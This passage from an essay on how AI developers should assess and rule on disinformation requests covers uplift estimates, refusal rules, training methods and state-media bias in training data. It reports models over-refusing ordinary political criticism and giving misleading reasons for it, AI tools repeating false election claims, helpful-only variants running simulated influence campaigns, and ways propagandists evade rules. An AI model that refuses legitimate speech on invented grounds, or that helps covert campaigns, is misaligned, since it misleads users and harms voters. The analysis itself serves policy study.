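This argument is persuasive for false articles and posts, which people have to come across, but weaker for conversations. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots would befriend people on social media and then misinform them, because it was "entirely speculative". By 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues could cite reports that covert operations were using AI to talk with members of the public. The sceptics also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong news media.

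*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the predicted AI disruption of the 2024 elections did not happen and that older influences, including politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more. It also draws on research into ordinary campaigning. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and had minimal impact. Both findings should lower estimates of what a stream of posts can do, although neither study tested long conversations with an AI.

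In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Altay's co-author considers newer persuasion experiments and still expects AI's effect on elections to "remain limited", because political views are hard to change and people tend to be sceptical. The forecast is reasonable, but the record of 2024 only weakly supports it. Models have improved since then, and a successful covert campaign might never have been discovered.

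The American midterms of November 2026 have not settled the dispute. In the week that early voting began in Texas, a video linked to Russia and probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the falsehoods. This does not show that the video changed votes, but it suggests that developers have more influence over the third stage than the division into stages implies, because their own products now help to spread content. After the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still treated the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

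The case against the sceptics rests more on cost and scale than on the power of any single text. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a study from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, argues that earlier operations needed many workers and left repetitive text that platforms could easily detect. AI systems can maintain many varied false identities and adjust them with little supervision. The study sees the main danger as a campaign's ability to make an opinion look common when hardly anyone holds it. The argument about demand only partly applies here, since people may encounter the apparent consensus without looking for misinformation. However, the study does not compare its example of a seven-day automated campaign with a human-run one, so the example illustrates the danger but does not measure how much AI adds to a campaign.

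How much a model adds could also depend on the propagandists' language skills. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted that models would most improve the messages of propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture. Without a model, such a group may write clumsy text that gives the campaign away. The experiments by Williams and colleagues only partly support this prediction, since they tested only English and the models were least convincing on local matters.

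The available prices suggest that AI makes writing almost free but persuasion only somewhat cheaper. Williams and colleagues estimate that ten articles a day from a Chinese content company would cost about $4,500 a month, while the same amount of text from Gemini would cost 30 cents. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on two experiments that put the cost of persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though traditional methods were still easier to scale up. The saving on persuasion is much smaller, probably because a campaign also has to find people who will listen.

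The Russian operation around the 2016 American election shows roughly what a disinformation campaign can do without a language model. Williams and colleagues cite estimates that it employed 400 people, published almost 1,000 items a week and reached 126 million Facebook users. A model could now do much of that writing, but researchers still disagree about whether the operation had much effect.

Uplift also depends on the defences against a campaign. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry was weaker before the midterms. The same model could do more damage in those conditions, even if its developer had changed nothing.

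### What the law and developers' own rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including harmful manipulation.

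The code describes this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. That would include a covert campaign to sway an election, but not a single false post. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still show by other means that it has met the duty under Article 55.

Article 5 of the Act separately bans certain manipulative uses of AI, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour, because they can observe it before release, whereas harm to society appears only afterwards. That is sensible, but their results show that this behaviour does not reliably predict whether people change their minds. A developer that reported only how often its model tried to manipulate people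 would leave out the model's effect on them, which is harder to measure.

Companies' safety frameworks differ on whether persuasion belongs among the gravest risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card come from Akbulut and colleagues' methods. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to be addressed through rules on model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

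OpenAI's choice is defensible if the danger comes mainly from organised campaigns, which a company can look for among its users' accounts. But a more persuasive model no longer triggers stronger safeguards before release. As a signatory of the code, OpenAI must still assess the models it offers in the EU for manipulation.

### What a sound estimate would contain

A sound estimate would start with a particular actor, such as a foreign agency with staff and money or a single activist with neither, and describe what that actor could do without the model, using human writers or other models. Quelle and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could be co-opted at least some of the time, so a propagandist whom one developer turns away can often use another developer's model. The developer therefore needs to estimate both how much language models in general add to a campaign and how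 much its own model adds to those already available, because the second could be close to zero even if the first is large.

The estimate would then combine the later stages. In simplified form, a campaign's average effect on its target population is the share of people it reaches multiplied by the lasting change in those people. The uplift is the difference between this product with the model and without it. Suppose a campaign reaches one percent of voters with long conversations, whether AI or people conduct them. Based on Hackenburg and colleagues' results after several months, the AI would have an advantage of 1.5 points among those reached, or 0.015 points across all voters. If the AI could instead hold ten times as many conversations as human staff, the uplift would rise to about 0.19 points, more than twelve times as much, even though the AI is no more persuasive.

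The shares of people reached in this example are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them. Developers can measure the cost of text, how often it passes for human and how much it persuades paid volunteers, ideally in each language and country that matters. They cannot yet measure how many people would talk at length with a stranger's chatbot outside an experiment, or how months of seeing false accounts agree with each other affect someone who never replies to them. Known campaigns are a poor guide to either. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relies on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors, which cover only detected operations.

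## Writing the rule: what to refuse, what to correct and what to fulfil

After estimating what its model could add to a disinformation campaign, a developer has to write a rule for requests that might be part of one. The rule can start from EbD-AI's principle that nobody should use an AI system to deceive people. A model cannot apply this principle directly, because it receives only a request for text. The deception happens later, when someone publishes the text under a false name or uses it to tell readers something untrue.

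The wording of a request is rarely enough to decide whether to refuse, correct or fulfil it, even when every statement in the requested text would be true. A campaigner, a novelist, a satirist, a teacher, a fact-checker and a state operator posing as 300 invented pensioners could all want the same short post in which a pensioner complains that the local hospital is failing.

### Four possible rules

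A developer could refuse requests based on the truth of the content, its topic, the user's intent, or the form of the text. The table shows how each rule, used alone, would handle five requests about an election.

| Request | By falsity | By topic | By intent | By form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's accurate leaflet | Fulfil | Refuse | Fulfil | Fulfil |
| A false post about the voting date, for a lesson | Refuse | Refuse | Fulfil | Fulfil |
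| The same post, for a propagandist who claims to be a teacher | Refuse | Refuse | Fulfil | Fulfil |
| An accurate but one-sided article, for a state outlet that hides its purpose | Fulfil | Refuse | Fulfil | Fulfil |
| 200 accurate posts by invented voters, with no stated purpose | Fulfil | Refuse | Fulfil | Refuse |

Only the topic rule stops every propagandist, and it stops the candidate and the teacher as well.

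A rule against false content lets the developer check claims against evidence without knowing anything about the user, and it applies the same test to every political party. It works well for settled matters, such as when and where people vote, but it misses slanted material, such as the claim that Ukraine cannot win. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed think tank based in Israel. The think tank's "sovereignty" index ranked countries in a way that favoured Russia, which a fact-checker would struggle to call false. The rule would also prevent a novelist from writing a politician who lies if it were applied strictly.

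A topic rule is easy to explain and requires no judgment about truth or motive, but it blocks a great deal of legitimate use. An alternative is to refuse only manipulation within the topic. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn this narrower boundary by training a small open-weight model to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. In one version, refusals of these requests rose from 9 to 85 percent, but refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 2 to 74 percent. The researchers did better when they added pairs of harmful and benign requests on the same subject. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the benign requests fell from 33 to 4 percent, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 92 to 88 percent. This result comes from one small model, but it weakens the case for refusing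 a whole topic just because finer distinctions are difficult.

Intent separates the teacher from the propagandist, so it would be the ideal basis for a rule if the model could observe it. OpenAI (2025) adopted a version of this rule for illicit activity in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. If a user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse even information that it would give to someone else. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule applies, it should typically assume the best. All 19,800 requests in the Zurich experiment openly asked for a deceptive post, so a model with a similar rule for disinformation would have declined them. However, a real propagandist would stop mentioning the deception to avoid a refusal.

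A rule about form is based on how the text would deceive. The text might impersonate a real organisation, speak for invented members of the public, or come in hundreds of variants that make one author look like many. OpenAI likewise defines covert influence operations by their hiding of "the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The rule covers accurate propaganda and applies whichever side the text supports. It also restricts fiction and ordinary campaigning, since a charity may want 20 versions of a letter so that real supporters can each choose one. An operator can evade the rule by requesting the posts one at a time from several accounts, so that no single request looks suspicious.

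A combination would probably work better than any of the four alone. The developer could base its main rule for influence operations on form, because they deceive by hiding who wrote the messages and making a few authors look like many. This rule would need exceptions for fiction and for letters that real people will sign. The developer could keep the falsity rule for matters with a clear answer, above all voting procedures, where a lie does serious damage and few people have a good reason to request one. A stated intention to deceive the public would justify refusal whatever the form. These rules would still allow the one-sided article for the covert outlet, and a rule that blocked it would also block most newspaper opinion columns.

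### Between refusal and compliance

Besides writing the post or declining, the model can correct the claim, soften it, add a warning, or reply with a question.

Correction suits a user who may believe the claim. Someone who asks for a post saying that the election has moved to Thursday might have been misled, so the model can give the real date and offer to write about that. A propagandist gains nothing from this answer, but it also does little for a novelist or teacher who needs a claim they know is false.

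Attenuation, or deliberately weakening the text, gives honest users more to work with. The model could include a short specimen in an explanation of how misleading posts work, so that a teacher has something to analyse and a propagandist has little to publish. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a comparable example, in which a user asks for a quotation from extremist propaganda and an explanation of its harm. The model should supply a brief quotation, label it clearly and explain why it is dangerous. A model that weakens a text should also say so. Otherwise an honest user may conclude that it can't do the task, or may rely on a text that does not do what they requested.

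A warning is the weakest measure, because the user can delete it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group remains unacceptable even when the model adds a disclaimer. Warnings are more useful when the user is the one at risk of being misled.

In 2025, OpenAI ruled out asking users about their intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse illicit requests. That seems right for disinformation too, because a liar can easily make up an answer, while an honest user has to justify an ordinary request to a machine. The model can instead ask about the task, such as whose name will appear on a letter. The answer can improve the draft, and it can also reveal the form of the text, as when the user wants 50 invented names.

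### When does helping pay?

A simple calculation shows what any rule has to balance. Let *p* be the chance that the person making a request is malicious, *B* the benefit of helping an honest person, and *H* the harm of helping a malicious one. The expected value of helping is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

and refusing is worth zero. Helping therefore pays when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, so that *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the threshold is 1/10. The model should help if fewer than one requester in ten is malicious.

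*H* should include only the harm the model adds, which is the uplift for this request. If a propagandist could achieve four fifths of the effect with another model, refusal prevents only the remaining fifth. But honest users may also have alternatives, which reduce *B*.

| Situation | *B* | *H* | Help if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The propagandist can get four fifths of the effect elsewhere | 1 | 1.8 | 36% |
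| Both can get four fifths of what they want elsewhere | 0.2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| The harm is three times as great, as it might be just before a vote | 1 | 27 | 4% |

The argument that "they could get it anyway" supports helping only if malicious users are more likely than honest ones to get the content elsewhere. They often are, since a paid operator will try several models, while a teacher with ten minutes to prepare a lesson may give up after one refusal.

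In 2025, OpenAI let its models translate, summarise or edit sensitive content that the user supplies, reasoning that the user already has the content and that many other tools can transform it. This argument is weaker for disinformation, because a foreign operator may have plenty of propaganda and lack only fluent, idiomatic text in the target's language. Translation could then be most of the help the model gives, though how much it helps depends on how good other translation tools are.

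The same arithmetic shows why attenuation is attractive. Suppose a labelled specimen gives the teacher 70 percent of the benefit and the propagandist 10 percent of the harmful effect. With the starting values, the specimen beats full help when *p* is above about 4 percent and beats refusal when *p* is below about 44 percent, so a model that is unsure about the user would choose it over a wide range. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever a weaker answer removes much more of the harm than of the benefit.

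All of this depends on *p*, the share of requests that are malicious, which is the number the model has the least information about. A small error in *p* can reverse the result. In the starting case, helping with all of 100 requests produces a net gain of 20 if eight are malicious, but a net loss of 20 if 12 are. No model can reliably tell from a few lines of text whether *p* is 8 or 12 percent. Models also rarely get feedback on their estimates, because users take the text elsewhere.

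Clues about intent also become less useful once people know that the model relies on them. Imagine that 20 percent of those who request false vaccine posts are malicious. Four fifths of the honest requesters mention a legitimate purpose, but only a fifth of the malicious ones do. Only about 6 percent of the people who mention one are therefore malicious, so the model should help them. Once all the malicious requesters learn to mention a purpose too, their share of this group rises to about 24 percent, and helping everyone in it does more harm than good.

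Propagandists also send more requests than other people. If one user in 100 is a propagandist who asks for 100 posts, and the rest ask for one each, about half of all requests are malicious. Each additional post probably does less harm than the one before, but the share of malicious users still understates the chance that a given request is malicious. This is another reason to pay attention to bulk requests, which a model can detect when they arrive in one conversation.

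A company is also likely to overestimate *H* relative to *B* unless it measures refusals of legitimate requests. It learns from the newspapers when its model helps a propagandist, but it seldom hears from a teacher who gave up after a refusal.

### What the published rules say

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need values as well as instructions so they can use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

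The honesty value offers limited protection against disinformation. Newsroom America summarises it as requiring the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model can meet this requirement and still write a deceptive post at a user's request, because it is not deceiving the user. Harm to the post's readers falls under minimising harm, which includes the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and under care for those affected.

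On political persuasion, the new Spec tells the model to approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems likely to want it. This rule permits one-sided speeches and leaflets, which any useful writing tool must be able to produce, but it also allows the covert outlet to request its article.

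The rule closest to influence operations is one of the Spec's "red lines". In the 2025 edition, OpenAI committed not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or the use of its models to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the red lines unchanged. Like a rule about form, this one depends partly on scale, which a model cannot judge when it sees one post at a time.

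OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit harmful uses of its services, including spam and scams. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI explained that such violations are hard to address through model behaviour because they concern what people later do with the text, so it deals with them mainly at the level of the whole system. This approach is sensible for covert campaigns, but it means that nobody can judge from the Spec alone how well OpenAI prevents them.

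Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a different approach. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks that the October revision may have widened the gap. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, reports Anthropic's statement that it works to "train Claude to be politically even-handed". A model with good character might recognise that a request to invent 50 outraged pensioners is dishonest even if no rule mentions pensioners. But outsiders can test whether a model follows a specific rule more easily than they can judge its character.

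Specific rules also have a weakness. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's revision is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model how to handle difficult cases. This would be a serious gap for disinformation, where most cases are difficult because few users say that they work for a foreign government.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, prohibited developers from using the model to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) record in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* Its examples included disinformation and passing off the model's output as human-written. These duties fall on the person using the model and do not specify how the model itself should respond.

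The Chinese company DeepSeek tells its users not to break local laws, and the Oversight Board reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI do the same. Local law alone is a poor guide for political speech. A model that followed only local law could help a government run a covert campaign abroad, which may be legal in that government's own country, but refuse to help a citizen mock a king, which may be a crime.

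Published rules also describe intended behaviour, and models do not always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84 percent. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on some important statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI still concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

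### The censorship objection

Critics can object that built-in ethics amounts to censorship by companies, or by the governments that pressure them. A refusal does not silence users, who can still write the post by hand. But if millions of people draft their letters, speeches and leaflets with a few models, those models' rules will affect which arguments people can make easily and well. The Oversight Board adds that a restriction in a model can carry over to every product that other companies build on it, often without their customers knowing.

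In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if its models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of the social good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a chain of command, in which the model follows instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority. This limits the model's discretion but not the company's, because OpenAI writes the rules at the top of the chain.

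The Oversight Board looked for signs that speech restrictions in some countries were affecting what models would write for people elsewhere. It tested ten models from six companies with seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, repeated each one five times and turned off the cloud providers' additional filters. They obtained 13,524 responses, and their automatic labelling of refusals agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time.

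Two of the requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem). On average, the models refused these 14 percent of the time for the permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent of the time for the restrictive ones. Results varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
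| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The gap did not appear for every kind of request. For both groups, the models declined 41 percent of requests for an opinion on a leader and refused more than 90 percent of requests for material that referred to violence.

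The models' explanations for refusing were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against President Xi Jinping of China, sometimes on the grounds that it did not write such material about any political leader. It then wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply to a user in Australia.

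The study shows a pattern in the refusals but, as the Board acknowledges, does not establish its cause. The refusals could come from biased training data, later training or deliberate policy. Ten jurisdictions are also too few to separate the effect of speech laws from that of other differences between places such as Thailand and Chile. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of free speech, so the laws cannot be the whole explanation. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

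Some of the refusals may nevertheless be a side effect of safeguards against manipulation. GPT-5 mini's refusals sometimes included the explanation that it should not produce "persuasive political messaging", regardless of which country the flyer was about. Such explanations are unreliable evidence of the real cause. But a developer that trains a model to avoid political manipulation should expect it to refuse some honest protesters, just as the model trained by López-Ávila and colleagues refused harmless prompts.

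### Three replies and how far they go

Developers can respond by publishing their rules. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the relevant part of its Spec was intended to cover all the reasons its models should refuse. The Oversight Board wants companies to go further by disclosing government requests that affect their models and telling users when a legal restriction or company policy has influenced an answer. When rules are published, people can criticise them and switch to another company. But publication would not have helped the user who wanted a flyer against Xi, because the policy that Claude Sonnet 4 cited did not appear to exist. Propagandists can also learn from published rules which purposes to claim, although this is a smaller problem for rules about form, which depend less on what users say about themselves.

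Developers can also promise to treat all sides alike, and outsiders can check this by changing only the name of the leader or party in a request, as the Oversight Board's study did. Equal treatment is valuable, but it does not guarantee much freedom. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly even-handed and still refused nearly a quarter of requests for ordinary political criticism. An even-handed rule can also have unequal results. If one party makes more false claims than another, a rule against false claims will obstruct it more often, and its supporters will regard the rule as biased.

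The Board itself prefers international human rights standards. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and the UN's Human Rights Committee regards laws that penalise criticism of the authorities as incompatible with the covenant. Under the UN's guiding principles for business, a company that faces conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights. These standards give a developer a principled reason, independent of the company's political preferences, to fulfil a request from someone in Brisbane for the flyer against the King of Thailand.

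Human rights standards are most useful against the objection when a state wants to suppress criticism. They give less guidance on where persuasion becomes manipulation, which a rule against disinformation has to settle. But they do support basing the rule on form rather than topic. A protest flyer is clearly protected speech, while a ministry that invents 10,000 citizens has no obvious claim to the same protection. A developer that refused to invent the citizens but wrote the flyer would have a good reply to the charge of censorship, provided tests showed that its model behaved that way.

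### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty for providers to align their models better with the truth, through open and democratic processes, and to represent a plurality of sources. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning confident and plausible answers that contain subtle errors, misleading references or biased information. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most of those apply only to particular sectors, professions or state bodies. Their proposal builds on precedents such as a German court's decision to hold Google liable for defamation caused by its autocomplete suggestions, which resemble a model's answers.

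The proposal addresses a real gap, but it works better against careless answers than against deliberate propaganda, because a propagandist who asks for a lie and gets it has not been misled. If lawmakers extended the duty to everything a model writes, it would share the faults of the falsity rule, since it would apply to text written for novelists and teachers but not to the slanted "sovereignty" index.

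Truth is also hard to specify in law. Wachter and colleagues argue that developers have reduced it to agreement with the training data, so a model's output is true only when reliable statements happen to be common in that data. Eliminating errors before release would require checking answers against an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, which does not exist. Somebody would therefore have to decide disputed cases. Wachter and colleagues insist on plural sources and democratic procedure, which is a reasonable safeguard where courts are independent. But a duty of truth could become another way to punish criticism in countries that already prosecute people for insulting their leaders.

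A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Lawmakers could require providers to take reasonable care over checkable claims that their products present to users as true, beginning with how, when and where to vote. This duty would leave requests for propaganda to other rules, but it could cover cases like the Texas Senate race, in which AI tools repeated a false accusation.

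## Training the rule into the model

A written rule has no effect until training makes the model follow it. Developers can choose the text that the model learns from in pre-training and shape how it responds to requests in post-training. Post-training provides most of the protection against people who deliberately ask for disinformation. The choice of pre-training data matters more for keeping the model from repeating propaganda to people who never asked for it.

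### Choosing the data

A developer can leave a source out of the training data or change how often the model sees it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions deduplication and classification among the company's methods for cleaning data. Similar tools could remove text from websites known for propaganda.

The resulting model could still write propaganda, because it would learn the necessary skills from other text. Novels contain convincing liars, and speeches and adverts present one side of a case. A model trained without any of this text would be of little use to a novelist or a campaigner. A model can also write some falsehoods without examples of deception, since one that can write a correct notice about a polling date can write the same notice with the wrong date.

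Anthropic tests "helpful-only" variants of its models, which have had less training against harmful requests, by having them run a simulated social media campaign over several weeks. The Mythos 5.1 variant scored 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 on one to inflame social divisions, while the fully trained model refused both tasks. The training data had evidently left the model able to run such campaigns, and the refusals came from post-training. The scores do not measure whether the campaigns would persuade real people, because Claude also played the targets. Anthropic adds that the test no longer clearly separates the most capable models.

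### State media in the training data

Propaganda in training data can affect the answers that honest users receive. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens with Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in Nature. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages from about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

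Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. A developer who blocked official outlets would therefore miss most of this text, which other websites had presumably copied.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other documents had a weaker effect. Since the unscripted articles covered similar events, the scripts' wording and slant seem to matter as well as their subject.

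Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers unlabelled and translated into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries, each home to more than 70 percent of a language's speakers, and found that models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

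That last result is a correlation, and outsiders do not know exactly what data commercial models were trained on. But the studies support one another well, and the researchers reproduced three of the six with newer models.

They believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, because governments were writing for human readers and developers happened to collect the text. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, may be a deliberate case. Some researchers suspect that its operators publish partly to get their stories into AI systems. A chatbot may repeat one of these stories because it was in the training data or because a web search found it, and better training data would help only in the first case. Dikaiakos (2025), in *Generative AI as a Disinformation Tool*, fears similar campaigns against science, in which bogus research enters the sources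 that developers collect. He is unsure whether anyone could identify such material automatically, let alone filter it reliably.

Developers can still reduce the problem by searching for known scripts instead of blocking domains, giving less weight to text that appears on many sites, and adding independent sources in languages that state media dominate. They can also ask the model the same political questions in several languages and compare the answers. Giving state media less weight is probably better than deleting it all, because historians and fact-checkers need a model that knows what governments have claimed. None of this would hinder a propagandist, who can supply the false claim in the request.

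### Example answers and preferences

Post-training often begins with example answers that follow the rule. These should include refusals and corrections, but also plenty of the political writing that the rule allows.

Examples show the model only what it should do. Preference training gives it two answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Jose and colleagues compared several training methods on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. They paired propagandistic articles with non-propagandistic ones on 1,000 topics and trained the model towards the non-propagandistic versions. They then requested propaganda on 250 new topics and used classifiers to judge the results.

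| Training method | Articles classified as propaganda | Rhetorical techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 77% | 24.1 |
| Preferences only (DPO) | 28% | 5.3 |
| Examples only (supervised fine-tuning) | 14% | 5.7 |
| Examples and preferences together (ORPO) | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods did much better than a written instruction. When the researchers told GPT-4o in its system message not to produce propaganda and then asked for some, the classifier still labelled 99 percent of the articles as propaganda.

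However, the classifiers measured style rather than truth. The preferred article was a plainer treatment of the same thesis, so the training taught the model to tone down its writing, and a calm article supporting a false claim could count as a success. The main results also include no test of over-refusal, and the trained model may have become worse at writing a rousing speech for an honest candidate.

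### What the training maximises

Many developers use preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *x* is a request from the training set and *y* is an answer the model generates. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for that answer, and E is the average over many requests and answers. The model in training, *π*, gives each possible answer a probability, and *π*₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage.

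KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. To compute it, the developer takes answers from the new model and averages the logarithm of *π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*), the new probability of each answer divided by the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The developer chooses *β*, which sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the old model.

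The penalty is necessary because the reward model makes mistakes. If it scores cautious answers slightly too high, training without the penalty could produce a model that refuses anything to do with elections. A larger *β* preserves more of the starting model's useful abilities and bad habits, but limits how thoroughly the model learns both the rule and any errors in the scores.

### From one label to changed behaviour

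Suppose a user asks for 20 short posts in which local people object to a hospital closure, without saying what they are for. The posts could be for a real residents' group or the start of a covert campaign. The developer has the model produce two answers. Answer A is 20 posts by invented residents. Answer B is several versions of a letter that real supporters could adapt, with a question about who will sign it.

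A human rater checks the answers against the developer's written rule, which prohibits invented citizens but not campaigning, and marks B as better. Without the rule, the rater might well have chosen A because it did exactly what the user asked.

The developer trains the reward model on many such labels. A common formula sets the probability that a rater prefers B at 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is B's score minus A's. If 88 percent of raters prefer B, *d* is about 2.

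Reinforcement learning then changes how often the model gives each of the two answers. Suppose the model originally gave answer B 10 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If no other answers were possible, the best solution to the objective would multiply those odds by e^(*d*/*β*).

| *β* | Answer B before training | Answer B after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
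| 0.5 | 10% | 86% |

The starting percentage is invented and real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows that the same label can have a weak or strong effect. An outsider who saw only the label could not tell how the model would behave.

The change also spreads to other requests, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. It may become less helpful to a charity that wants 20 versions of a letter for its members. To prevent this, the developer needs comparisons in which the helpful answer to the charity is rated higher.

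### Written principles and reasoning

Human labels are expensive, so developers replace many human raters with a model that compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a related method called character training, which rewards Claude for answers that reflect a set of values and traits. One aim is for Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and rigour.

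This makes the rule easier to revise, since the developer can change a sentence and have the judge label the answers again. But a judge that misapplies the principle will repeat the mistake in thousands of labels. If the principle is vague, the labels will depend on the judge's own tendencies.

Developers can also train a model to reason about a policy before it answers, an approach that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The developer first gives the model the policy and collects answers in which the model works through the relevant parts. A judge selects the good answers, and the developer uses them to train the model to reason the same way without being shown the policy. Reinforcement learning can then reward answers that comply.

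For the hospital request, such a model could work out that the invented authors matter more than the number of posts. This should help with cases that no training example covers. But the model cannot determine by reasoning alone whether the residents' group exists, and it can reason sensibly and still reach the wrong answer.

### An experiment on political persuasion

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila and colleagues, September 2026) studied how the choice of training examples affects a model's refusals of political requests. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers used software to generate about 40,000 requests for political manipulation or propaganda that varied in subject, length, style and supposed author.

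The model was instructed to refuse requests and wrote the refusals for its own training data, which another model, WildGuard, checked. After one attempt, almost 20 percent of the requests had no acceptable refusal. Developers often discard such requests, although these may be the hardest and therefore the most useful. Repeated attempts reduced the share to 0.2 percent.

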